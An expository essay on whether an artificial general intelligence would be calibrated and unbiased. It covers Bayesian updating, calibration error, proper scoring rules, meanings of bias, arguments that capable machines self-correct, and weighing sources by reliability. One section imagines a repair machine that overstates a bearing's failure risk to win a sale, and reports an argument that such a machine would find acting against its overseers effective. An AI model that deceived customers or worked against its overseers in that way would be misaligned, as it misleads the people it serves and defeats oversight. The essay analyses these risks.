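# Would an artificial general intelligence be unbiased and calibrated, and how would it weigh its sources?

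## What it means for a machine to be calibrated and unbiased

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable person. Some writers expect an AGI to hold its beliefs as probabilities, to weigh each report by the reliability of its source and its fit with the machine's other beliefs, and so to avoid the prejudices that distort human judgment. Others answer that the training data, the designers and the designers' incentives would reintroduce bias, and that even faultless reasoning starts from assumptions that may be wrong. Part of the disagreement arises because the two camps use the words "calibrated" and "unbiased" to mean different things. Calibration has an exact definition, but "unbiased" has at least four meanings, and a machine can be unbiased in one sense and biased in another.

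### Credence and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Evidence changes credences through Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the credence in a claim before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

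Suppose a machine has to judge whether a water pump has a failing bearing. One pump in five has one, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A certain vibration occurs in 60% of pumps with a failing bearing and in 10% of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio is 6. If the machine detects the vibration, the odds become 6 to 4 and its credence rises from 20% to 60%. Then it finds that the pump is running at a normal temperature, as 30% of failing pumps and 90% of sound ones do. The likelihood ratio for this evidence is one third, so the odds fall to 1 to 2 and the credence to 33%.

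Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The pump's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), start at −1.39, rise by 1.79 for the vibration and fall by 1.10 for the temperature, ending at −0.69 (with rounding). Pieces of evidence add up this way only if they are independent. If sound pumps that vibrate also tend to run hot, the machine cannot treat the two readings as separate.

Bayes' rule doesn't specify the prior. If a machine started with a prior that only one pump in fifty was failing, the same vibration would raise its estimate to 11%, with no error in the arithmetic. Under the rule, no evidence can change a credence of exactly 0 or 1.

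### Calibration and how to score it

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Of the claims that a calibrated forecaster holds at 70%, seven in ten turn out true. This is a property of a whole record, so a single claim held at 70% that proves false is no sign of error. Here is an invented record of ten claims, grouped by confidence:

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
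|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |

The forecaster looks overconfident at the top of the scale, but ten claims are far too few to be sure. Someone whose 90% claims come true 90% of the time would still get at least one of four such claims wrong about a third of the time.

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, the average gap with each group weighted by its size:

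expected calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |share true − average confidence|

Here n is the number of claims in a group and N is the number in the whole record, so the ten claims give 4/10 × 0.15 = 0.06. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), a study of confidence in language models, uses this formula with ten groups of equal size.

A calibration error is hard to interpret without knowing how the claims were grouped by confidence, because the grouping affects the result. Suppose that 100 claims stated at 62% come true 78 times, and 100 claims stated at 78% come true 62 times. If they all go in one group running from 60% to 80%, the average confidence and the share true are both 70%. The measured error is then zero, although the forecaster was off by 16 points on both sets. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that grouping can hide errors in this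 way, and *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, sampling noise aside, grouping can only lower the apparent error. But if the groups are very narrow, each holds too few claims for its share true to mean much.

Weather forecasters had a different worry much earlier, which was that a bad scoring system changes what people forecast. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", so that they forecast something other than what they expected. He proposed a score that would give them no reason to. In its modern yes-or-no form, the Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability x and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

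Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (x − y)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The ten claims in the table score 0.209.

A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true credence gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. For a forecaster with credence p who states x, two lines show that the Brier score qualifies:

expected score = p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

= (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

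The forecaster's stated probability x does not affect p(1 − p), and (x − p)² reaches its minimum of zero only when x = p, so the forecaster gets the best expected score only by honestly reporting p.

Other reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance instead of the squared distance, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 who reports x expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x, or 0.7 − 0.4x. This is smallest at x = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Marking answers only as right or wrong is a milder case. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classes it as proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who favours the right answer at 51% gets the same mark as one who favours it at 99%, and so has no reason to report the difference. The paper classes the logarithmic score, which is the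 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, as strictly proper.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) points out that expected calibration error is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster can get a perfect score while conveying little information. Suppose a forecaster says "50% heads" before every toss of a fair coin. Over many tosses half come up heads, so the calibration error is zero, and nobody could do better. If the forecaster then says "50%" to every item on a list of historical claims, half of them true, the calibration error is still zero, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which claims are true.

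The missing quality is resolution, which is how well differing confidence levels separate true claims from false ones. A standard decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy expresses the Brier score as a calibration term (which meteorologists call "reliability"), minus resolution, plus the uncertainty of the questions. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that scoring a record three times gives all three terms. The ten claims score 0.209 as issued. They score 0.200 when each stated figure is replaced by the share of its group that came true, so that 90% becomes 75%, and 0.250 when every claim is put at the overall share of 50%. Uncertainty is therefore 0.250, resolution lowered the score by 0.050, and miscalibration raised it by 0.009.

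So the overconfident forecaster in the table beats the perfectly calibrated one who always says 50%, by 0.209 to 0.250, and is the better one to consult. Brier's real data had the same shape. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who put the chance of rain at 30% every time, which was exactly how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. (Brier's original scale runs to 2, so these figures are double the modern ones.)

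*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. According to the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, a statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration, but it cannot supply resolution. For example, an engineer can relabel a machine's 90% as 75%, but this won't enable the machine to tell true claims from false ones if it could not do so before.

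### Four meanings of "bias"

In statistics, and in most of what follows, bias is systematic error in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased, but one that reads two kilograms heavy or light at random is only imprecise, because its errors average out over many readings. An unbiased forecaster can still be poorly calibrated, because errors can cancel. A forecaster who says 90% when the right probability is 75%, and equally often says 10% when it is 25%, has an average error of zero but a poor calibration score.

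Psychologists more often use "bias" to mean a violation of the norms of reasoning. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024), a survey of the philosophical literature, traces this usage to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who documented errors such as judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the pump case, the corresponding mistake would be to ignore how rare failing bearings are and convert a likelihood ratio of 6 directly into a credence of 86%. Not everyone agrees that every such shortcut is a bias. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that quick rules of thumb often do as well as laborious methods.

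Slant is one-sided treatment of a contested question. A briefing on nuclear power may contain only true sentences and still be slanted, if it lists every reactor accident but leaves out the deaths from coal smoke. Scoring its sentences for calibration would not reveal the slant, which comes from the choice of what to include.

The remaining sense of bias comes from machine learning, where bias is necessary. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that let a learner generalise beyond its data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning is impossible without it. For example, suppose a learner must label each of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no features "yes" or "no", and has seen the correct labels for six. Four rules fit those six labels, one for each way of labelling the other two cases. For each unseen case, two of these rules give "yes" and two give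 "no", so a learner with no preference among rules has no basis for predicting either label. Seeing the seventh label would not help with the eighth, because the two remaining rules would still disagree about it.

Human vision depends on the same sort of assumption. Johnson's example is a shaded circle on a flat page, which people see as a bump or a hollow because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. That assumption is usually right on the Earth's surface, but it would be systematically wrong for a creature living over glowing cracks in the sea floor. The prior in Bayes' rule is a similar kind of assumption, and it too can suit one environment and mislead in another. A machine with no bias of this kind could not learn at all.

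In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly proposes that bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. If he is right, calling a machine unbiased is incomplete without naming the standard. Johnson imagines a program that screens applicants for graduate study in mathematics, trained on records of which past students succeeded, most of them men. It rejects a woman named Mary. The program may show no systematic error relative to the pattern in its records, but it is biased relative to the norm that equally able applicants get equal treatment.

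The choice of standard matters just as much for factual beliefs. People once followed the evidence they had and concluded that the sun goes round the earth. The review of Kelly's book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that they were not biased, since the norm that binds a thinker is to follow the evidence, which they did. On the reviewer's reading, Kelly also counts accuracy as a norm, and by that norm they went systematically wrong. An AGI that reasoned perfectly from misleading data would likewise be unbiased by the standard of evidence but biased by the standard of truth. People who promise an unbiased machine usually want it to meet both standards, but good reasoning alone ensures only that it follows the evidence.

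The same reviewer objects that Kelly's account counts too much as bias. Someone who makes the same slip in every long division departs systematically from a norm, and so does a referee who calls the same wrong foul on both teams, yet few people would call either of them biased. Kelly defends his account by saying that he wants to capture the theoretically important notion near the everyday word, and that it is acceptable to depart somewhat from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

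Johnson defends a rival account, in which a bias is whatever steers a reasoner to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. On this account, a bias can be good or bad. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that in many standard cases of bias, the evidence does not fit several conclusions. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, rejects Kelly's idea that the word "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. These disputes don't remove the need to name a standard, because Johnson's neutral account also requires some further test to separate harmful biases from useful ones.

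Kelly's account also helps to explain why people so rarely find bias in themselves, because they check their beliefs against their own norms and find that the beliefs meet them. Designers could miss a machine's bias in the same way if they audit it against the norms they built into it.

### What a system estimates and what it states

Brier's hedging forecasters believed one thing and announced another. A machine can show the same split, and researchers can measure some of it in language models. At each step in generating text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Those probabilities are not yet credences, because different wordings of one belief, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The answer is Paris", divide the probability among them. A low probability for one wording therefore need not mean doubt about the fact.

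Xie and colleagues get round this by letting the model answer and then asking it whether the answer is correct, yes or no. They take the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" and divide the figure for "Yes" by the sum of both. If "Yes" has 0.54 and "No" has 0.18, the confidence is 0.54/0.72, or 75%. The model may have written its original answer without expressing any doubt. Its internal estimate could then be well calibrated while its assertions are overconfident, and a user who sees only the text could not tell. The yes-or-no figure is itself drawn from an output, so it is only indirect evidence of the internal estimate.

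The gap between estimate and assertion depends partly on training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This logarithmic score pushes the model towards honest probabilities about what people write, which may differ from what is true. In post-training, developers may train the model on example answers, with the same penalty, or on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. They may also use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can depend on whether an answer is correct or on whether a human judge likes it. Unless the developers build a proper scoring rule into that reward, this stage doesn't reward a model for reporting a 60% credence as 60%. Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning pushes models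 towards overconfidence.

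## The argument that a capable machine would correct its own errors

Even if training leaves a machine overconfident or misinformed, optimists expect the damage to be temporary, because a capable enough machine would find its errors and remove them. Several writers have supplied parts of this argument, and most of them were issuing a warning, since a machine that corrects its own errors would also be good at getting what it wants. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

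1. Wrong or incoherent beliefs make a system worse at achieving its goals, whatever those goals are.
2. A capable enough system can detect such errors in itself.
3. It can remove them, by rewriting its own code or designing a successor, at a price worth paying.
4. The errors then stay removed, because a more rational system has no reason to bring them back.

Therefore a capable machine will approach coherent credences that change by Bayes' rule, and its false beliefs will tend to disappear.

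### Why a machine would want to improve its reasoning

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argues that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless something counteracts the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference talk on the paper, he illustrates the harm of irrationality with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, using time and energy without ever being better off.

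Omohundro uses the expected utility theorem from economics to generalise from this case. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the agent's credences. On Omohundro's reading, an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility and updated its credences by Bayes' rule, or it can lose resources without gaining anything it values.

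People also have such weaknesses, and Omohundro argues that they persist because markets and natural selection create pressure to fix a weakness only when a competitor is already exploiting it. A machine that can examine its own structure can also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. He expects it to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without the theorem in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that better reasoning helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all have reason to improve their reasoning. They would also have reason to gather information. The value of a piece of information is how much having it improves the expected result of the agent's best decision.

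Suppose that, for the water pump in the previous section, leaving a failing bearing in place costs $400 and replacing any bearing costs $100. At a credence of 20%, leaving the pump alone has an expected cost of $80, so the machine leaves it alone. If the machine checks for the vibration first, it finds it in 20% of pumps and replaces those bearings at $100 each. In the other 80%, its credence in a failing bearing drops to 10% and the expected cost to $40. The average cost is now 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40, or $52, so the check is worth $28. But if a new bearing cost $300, the machine would leave the pump alone whatever it found, and the check would be worth nothing. Bostrom's argument therefore gives a machine a reason to correct a belief only if the correction could change its decisions.

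*Why will an AGI be rational?*, a post on a discussion forum, defends the claim that errors stay removed. It considers a series of machines, each designed by the one before. Some biases give a machine a motive to change itself. With hyperbolic discounting, for example, an agent prefers the larger and later of two rewards while both are far off, but switches to the smaller one when it comes within reach. An agent that foresees the switch has reason to prevent it. According to the post, the series should therefore continue until it reaches a design with nothing left to correct, and most such designs would probably be rational.

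The post allows for one exception, a machine with a strong irrational aversion to modifying its irrationalities. It calls such cases artificial and much less numerous, but it offers no evidence on whether training tends to produce them, which matters more than their number. A more ordinary problem is that many biases don't look like flaws to the system that has them. For example, a machine that starts with too low an estimate of how often bearings fail will find no conflict like the one the discounting agent can see in its plans.

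J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, gives a reason to expect machines to make fewer errors in the first place. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he argues that people rationalise their desires and deceive themselves because they evolved in a contest between liars and lie detectors, where the safest way to tell a lie was to believe it. Machines need not inherit that history, and Hall expects them to have better insight into their own motives and hopes that they will be "free of our blindnesses". He also suggests that an understanding of economics and game theory would survive repeated self-improvement, because an AI that had it would hardly consider losing it an improvement. Hall presents this as a possibility that depends on how people build the machines, and he finds it easy to imagine machines competing to deceive each other. His argument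 also covers only the errors that come from human biology. A machine that learns from human writing could pick up the results of human self-deception without the instinct behind them.

### What the betting and accuracy theorems prove

Two families of theorems support the claim that incoherent beliefs leave whoever holds them worse off. Credences, or degrees of belief, are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. They must lie between 0 and 1, a claim that is certain to be true must get 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true must equal the sum of the credences in each.

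A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the simplest case. Someone with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Together the bets cost $1.02 and always return exactly $1. The encyclopedia's main entry on the subject gives the general theorem that if a person's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Roughly speaking, the converse also holds, and no such set exists for prices that obey the rules.

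The second family of arguments uses a scoring rule instead of a bookmaker. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) traces both ideas to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A person is coherent in the betting sense if no finite set of bets they consider fair is sure to do worse than not betting, and in the scoring sense if no rival set of forecasts is sure to get a better Brier score than their own.

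*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a pair of credences that fails both tests. Suppose a machine gives 0.95 to "the bearing has failed" and 0.55 to "some part of the pump has failed". The bearing is part of the pump, so the second credence should be at least as high as the first. A bookmaker can sell the machine a bet that pays $1 if the bearing has failed for 95 cents, and buy from it a bet that pays $1 if some part has failed for 55 cents. The table shows the machine's result from the two bets, along with the total Brier penalty over the two claims for its credences and for a rival pair that gives each claim 0.75.

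| What turns out to be true | Machine's result from the bets | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bearing has failed | −$0.40 | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Only another part has failed | −$1.40 | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Nothing has failed | −$0.40 | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The machine loses money in every row, and the rival forecast beats it in every row. Plotting the two credences as a point in a square shows why. Three corners of the square are possible outcomes, while the fourth, a failed bearing in a pump with no failed part, is impossible. The coherent pairs of credences fill the triangle between the three possible corners. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the true corner. Moving a point from outside the triangle to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. In this case, the nearest point is 0.75 and 0.75.

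Predd and colleagues prove that the same holds for any finite list of claims and any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. For every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens, and no coherent set has an alternative that is sure to score at least as well.

The accuracy theorem answers the complaint that Dutch books matter only to someone who gambles. The encyclopedia's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that arguments of this kind value a belief purely as a belief, not by the choices it leads to. An incoherent machine is less accurate than it could be, even if it never bets. This gives it a motive to change only if accuracy matters to its goals or its training penalises inaccuracy.

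Both families of theorems establish only coherence, and a machine can be coherent while assigning a 99% probability to the Earth being flat and 1% to it not being flat.

### Whether the losses are large enough to matter

An agent has less reason to correct incoherent beliefs when they expose it only to a possible loss than when they cause an actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent agent can refuse to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and would be sure to win if someone offered it the same bets with the sides swapped. Bostrom likewise concedes that a machine that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and may save effort by leaving them alone. He also notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own.

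The philosopher Adam Bales examines the matter in most detail in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), which asks whether an AGI would rid itself of every pattern of choice that exposes it to a sure loss. Most of his discussion concerns preferences, but the benefits and drawbacks he weighs apply to credences too. He starts with institutions that remain exploitable despite fierce competition. A three-member company board that decides by majority vote will have cyclic preferences if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Companies still use majority voting, presumably because this weakness does them little harm or the method has other advantages.

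Bales then argues that immunity to Dutch books offers little protection. Fraudsters rarely construct clever sequences of bets. They feed their victims false information, and skilled investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. Teaching a machine about the stock market might therefore do more good than putting the same effort into making it perfectly coherent. This point weakens the case for coherence more than the case for accuracy, because a machine that followed Bales's advice would tolerate some inconsistency but work hard to learn the facts about what it traded.

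Bales also finds a gap in the theorem that Omohundro relied on. Its continuity assumption rules out an agent that would always pay a penny to avoid a disaster, however tiny the risk. Nobody has found a way to guarantee that such an agent loses, though it may look foolish. So avoiding sure losses would not by itself make a machine maximise expected utility.

In *AI prediction case study 5*, a review of Omohundro's thesis, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh consider it nearly certain that an AI with an ordinary goal could come to improve itself in the way Omohundro describes. They offer humans as a counterexample to the stronger claim that AIs very probably would. People seldom try to become more rational, and some have refused on principle. The Puritan preacher John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. People also lose small sums to extended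 warranties and marketing tricks without being ruined, so an AI equally good at limiting its losses would be under only weak pressure to improve itself.

A commenter on the review replied that people face limits an AI would not, since learning takes up much of a short life and old age soon erodes what they have learned. On this view, human neglect of reasoning shows only that self-improvement is hard for humans. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it makes the prediction depend on how hard self-improvement would be for a machine, and the optimistic argument had assumed it would be easy.

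The optimists have another answer, which comes from Frank Ramsey, the philosopher who originated the Dutch book argument. Ramsey regarded every choice under uncertainty as a kind of bet, so that someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run. If so, a machine's errors could lead to losses even without a bookmaker to exploit them. Bales accepts that ordinary events could expose an incoherent agent in this way, though he thinks they would justify only limited immunity to such losses. He concludes that this kind of pressure should push an AGI towards coherent reasoning, especially in situations that it meets often or in which others could seriously exploit it. The evidence supports this weaker conclusion better than Omohundro's.

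### The cost of exact reasoning

Removing every error would take a lot of computation, even for a machine that tried to do it. A complete set of credences over n yes-or-no claims needs a probability for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. Twenty claims have about a million combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An AGI would hold far more than 300 beliefs. If few of the claims bear on one another, a program can use this to calculate exact answers quickly, but computer scientists know of no fast method that works in general.

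Bales reports a further argument, from work by Iris van Rooij, Peter Bossaerts and others, that behaving as if one maximised expected utility is no easier than doing the calculation. A machine whose behaviour always matched the right answers would have solved the same intractable problem in some other way. Bales thinks this does not refute the optimists, because a machine could use a coarser description of the world or approximate the exact answer.

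Approximations can introduce bias, however. Suppose a pump has two vibration sensors that always agree because they measure the same thing. A machine that tracked every dependence among its readings would count the two as one and raise its credence in a failing bearing from 20% to 60%. A machine that saved computation by treating all readings as independent would apply the likelihood ratio of 6 twice and arrive at 90%. Wherever readings overlap like this, the shortcut exaggerates the evidence. A commenter on the forum post about rational AGI made the related point that some biases are useful rules of thumb for a reasoner short of information. Such a bias may need adjusting, but simply removing it could make the machine's judgments worse.

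Omohundro anticipated the problem that finding errors takes resources. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he treats thinking as one more use of scarce resources. A rational system spends time on a calculation until acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further, and it divides memory and computing time among its tasks so that a little more of either would bring the same gain in any of them. His own theory therefore predicts that a machine would recheck the sensor shortcut if the resulting mistakes were losing it many bearings, but would leave errors in place wherever the effort of finding them outweighed the harm they did.

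### The flat-Earth argument

In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a capable machine would detect its false beliefs. They consider a developer who wants an AI to believe that the Earth is flat.

The developer begins by assembling training data in which only flat-Earthers discuss the planet's shape. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could work on an immature system, but everything else the system learns would undermine its belief in a flat Earth. Ships sink below the horizon as they sail away, the planets follow their orbits, and Eratosthenes estimated the Earth's circumference in antiquity from shadows and trigonometry. To protect the belief, the developer would also have to withhold trigonometry, shadows and tides, which would cripple the machine.

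Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the world is too complicated for a mind to predict well from a table of separate facts. A good predictor needs general machinery that notices when something doesn't fit, forms a hypothesis to explain it, and looks for a test. Such a mind might notice that the distances between three cities don't match a flat surface. It would work out that the Earth is round by the same process it uses to learn everything else, so a developer who deleted that belief would not remove it for long. Even if the developer altered the part of the network that held the belief, a clever system might notice that something was preventing it from reaching a particular conclusion.

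Bayes' rule shows how quickly small clues can overturn a confident belief. Suppose the machine starts with odds of a million to one in favour of a flat Earth, then sees independent clues that are each three times as probable if the Earth is round. After 13 clues its credence in a flat Earth is below 50%, and after 20 it is about 0.03%. Yudkowsky and Soares give a historical example with a much smaller discrepancy, an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that helped Einstein to see that Newton's theory was wrong.

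They concede that a civilisation that deeply understood minds could perhaps build an excellent predictor with one false belief protected from correction. But they think developers with anything like present tools are unlikely to manage this, and they expect it to get harder as AI becomes more capable.

A system could try to keep the belief that the Earth is flat by adding assumptions, for example that light bends downwards over water. But that assumption would also have to fit the measurements of surveyors and astronomers, and a system that kept adding exceptions would make worse predictions. The argument is therefore convincing for the shape of the Earth, because a flat Earth would conflict with so many other observations.

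### Which beliefs come under pressure

Many of the beliefs that people worry about have far fewer connections to other facts. For example, Julius Caesar started a civil war in January 49 BC by leading an army across the Rubicon, and historians disagree about whether he did so mainly because he feared prosecution if he gave up his command. A machine could be wrong about this and still predict eclipses, repair pumps and navigate ships as well as any other machine.

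Suppose that two machines begin with credences of 30% and 70% that Caesar acted mainly from fear of prosecution. The surviving evidence favours that account by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so the machines move to 34% and 74%. They remain 40 points apart even though both applied Bayes' rule correctly, and no later observation is likely to settle the matter. The disagreement would not make either machine's decisions worse, so by Bostrom's measure further evidence would have no value to them unless they valued the truth about Caesar for its own sake.

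An optimist can reply that beliefs about motives are less isolated than they look, because they depend on general knowledge of how ambitious people behave. A capable machine might also draw more from Caesar's writings and Cicero's letters than historians have. It could judge the motives of politicians whose private diaries came to light later, then check its answers against the diaries to learn how far to trust such judgments. This would probably remove some overconfidence, but it would help with Caesar only if those politicians were similar enough to him, and their diaries might be self-serving too.

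Most contested questions lie between these extremes. A rise in the minimum wage shows up in employment figures, but so do recessions, migration and changes in technology. A machine with a mistaken view of the policy's effects would make slightly worse forecasts, and might need years of data to discover why. The pressure to correct an error grows with the number of predictions it spoils, how soon the failures are noticed, and how serious their consequences are. Political and moral controversies often persist because the evidence arrives slowly or is ambiguous, so self-correction would be weakest on many of the subjects where people most want an impartial judge.

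### Accurate beliefs and candid speech

A machine could correct all its mistaken beliefs and still mislead people. For example, a repair company's machine might have a well-founded credence of 60% that a bearing is failing, but tell the customer that the bearing is certain to fail. The sale depends on what the machine tells the customer, while the machine's own planning depends on its credence, so it can benefit from exaggerating the risk while keeping its credence accurate.

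Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude from their argument that general machinery for finding truths would find that acting against its overseers' wishes is often an effective way to reach a goal. Removing self-deception, as Hall hopes, would eliminate one source of false statements, but the machine could still lie deliberately, and knowing exactly what was true would help it lie well.

Hall replies that cheating benefits a machine only in the short run, because a machine with no fixed lifespan would have to hide its misdeeds indefinitely. Hall adds that machines could open their code to inspection to guarantee their honesty. Bostrom likewise notes that an agent might make keeping its commitments a goal in itself, and let others verify that it had done so, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it. These incentives work only if other parties can compare a machine's statements with its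 beliefs, which the pump's owner can't do from the repair estimate alone.

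## How a rational reasoner weighs reports from sources of known reliability

A pump's owner who cannot look inside the repair company's machine can still work out how far to trust its estimate if they know how often such estimates turn out right. An AGI would be in the same position with most of what it read. It could apply Bayes' rule to a report just as it would to a vibration or temperature reading, because the probability of receiving the report depends on whether the claim is true. The calculation is simplest when the reasoner already knows how reliable each source is, which is a separate problem to solve.

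### One report, then another

Two rates describe a source on a given kind of yes-or-no question. The true-positive rate is how often the source asserts a claim when it is true, and the false-positive rate is how often it asserts a claim when it is false. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio of the report:

posterior odds = prior odds × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

As before, one pump in five has a failing bearing, so the prior is 20%. Suppose a mechanic reports a failing bearing in 90% of failing pumps and 10% of sound ones. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the odds of a failing bearing from 1:4 to 9:4 and the credence from 20% to 69%. A report that the bearing is sound has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 and lowers the credence from 20% to just under 3%.

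A second mechanic has rates of 60% and 40%, a ratio of only 1.5. If this mechanic independently examines the pump and also reports a failing bearing, the credence rises to 77%. In log-odds, the sum is −1.39 + 2.20 + 0.41 = 1.22, and the order of the reports doesn't matter.

Both rates matter, because a mechanic who condemned every pump would catch every failing bearing, but the report would be just as common for sound pumps and should change nobody's mind. The first mechanic's 90% is also easy to confuse with the owner's 69%. *Hume versus Price on miracles and prior probabilities* (1987) calls the first kind of figure the reliability of the witness, which is the probability of the report if the event happened, and the second the credibility of the testimony, which is the probability of the event given the report.

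### Questions with more than two answers

Now take a four-option question and a source that answers correctly with probability r. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. If option B is right, the source names B with probability r. If B is wrong, the source names B only by making a mistake and then landing on B out of three possible mistakes, which has probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing one by the other gives the shift in the log-odds of the option that the source names:

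change in log-odds = log(3r/(1 − r))

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as a benchmark for how far a language model should move towards a hint. The table applies the formula to sources of different accuracy.

| Source's accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Change in log-odds | Credence, starting from 25% | Credence, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
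| 5% | 0.16 | −1.85 | 5% | 19% |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 3 | +1.10 | 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 12 | +2.48 | 80% | 95% |
| 95% | 57 | +4.04 | 95% | 99% |

On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than random guessing, so its answer should not change a reasoner's beliefs. An answer from a source with lower accuracy should reduce the reasoner's confidence in the option it names. Suppose a reasoner gives 60% to A, 20% to B and 10% each to C and D. If a source with 5% accuracy names A, the probability of A falls to 19%. The other three options keep their relative proportions, and B becomes the most likely at 40%.

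When a source chooses among K options and is right with probability r, its report has weight log((K − 1)r/(1 − r)), which is zero when r is 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace noticed two centuries ago, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, that the effect of a report therefore depends on the number of options. If a witness who is right four times in ten announces the number drawn from an urn, the report lowers belief in that number when the urn holds two numbers but raises it when the urn holds three.

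With two options, the formula also implies that a reasoner should switch answers only if the source asserting the opposite answer is more reliable than the reasoner is confident. Someone who is 80% confident in an answer should keep it when a source that is 70% reliable contradicts it, but their confidence should fall to 63%. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) builds a test for language models on this rule.

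The assumption that all mistakes are equally likely often fails. People who get the capital of Australia wrong tend to say Sydney. If a source is right 70% of the time on such questions, and 80% of its wrong answers are the tempting option, then the likelihood ratio when it names that option is 0.7/0.24, or 2.9, while the formula would give 7.

### Copied reports and shared errors

The second mechanic's report raised the owner's credence from 69% to 77% because it was independent of the first. If the second mechanic had only read the first one's report and signed it, the signature would have been equally likely whether the bearing was failing or sound, so its likelihood ratio would have been 1 and the credence should have stayed at 69%.

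Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, turn this into a rule for any number of reports. They trace each report back to the distinct observations behind it and count each observation once, so a report that only quotes or summarizes an earlier one leaves the log-odds unchanged. The rule is meant for exchanges in which people quote a model's output and the quotations return to the model as if they were new evidence.

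Retelling can also introduce mistakes. If each person in a chain passes on a yes-or-no answer correctly 90% of the time, the answer is right 66% of the time after five people and 55% after ten. Laplace showed that as the chain gets longer, a rational listener's credence moves back toward what it would have been without the testimony.

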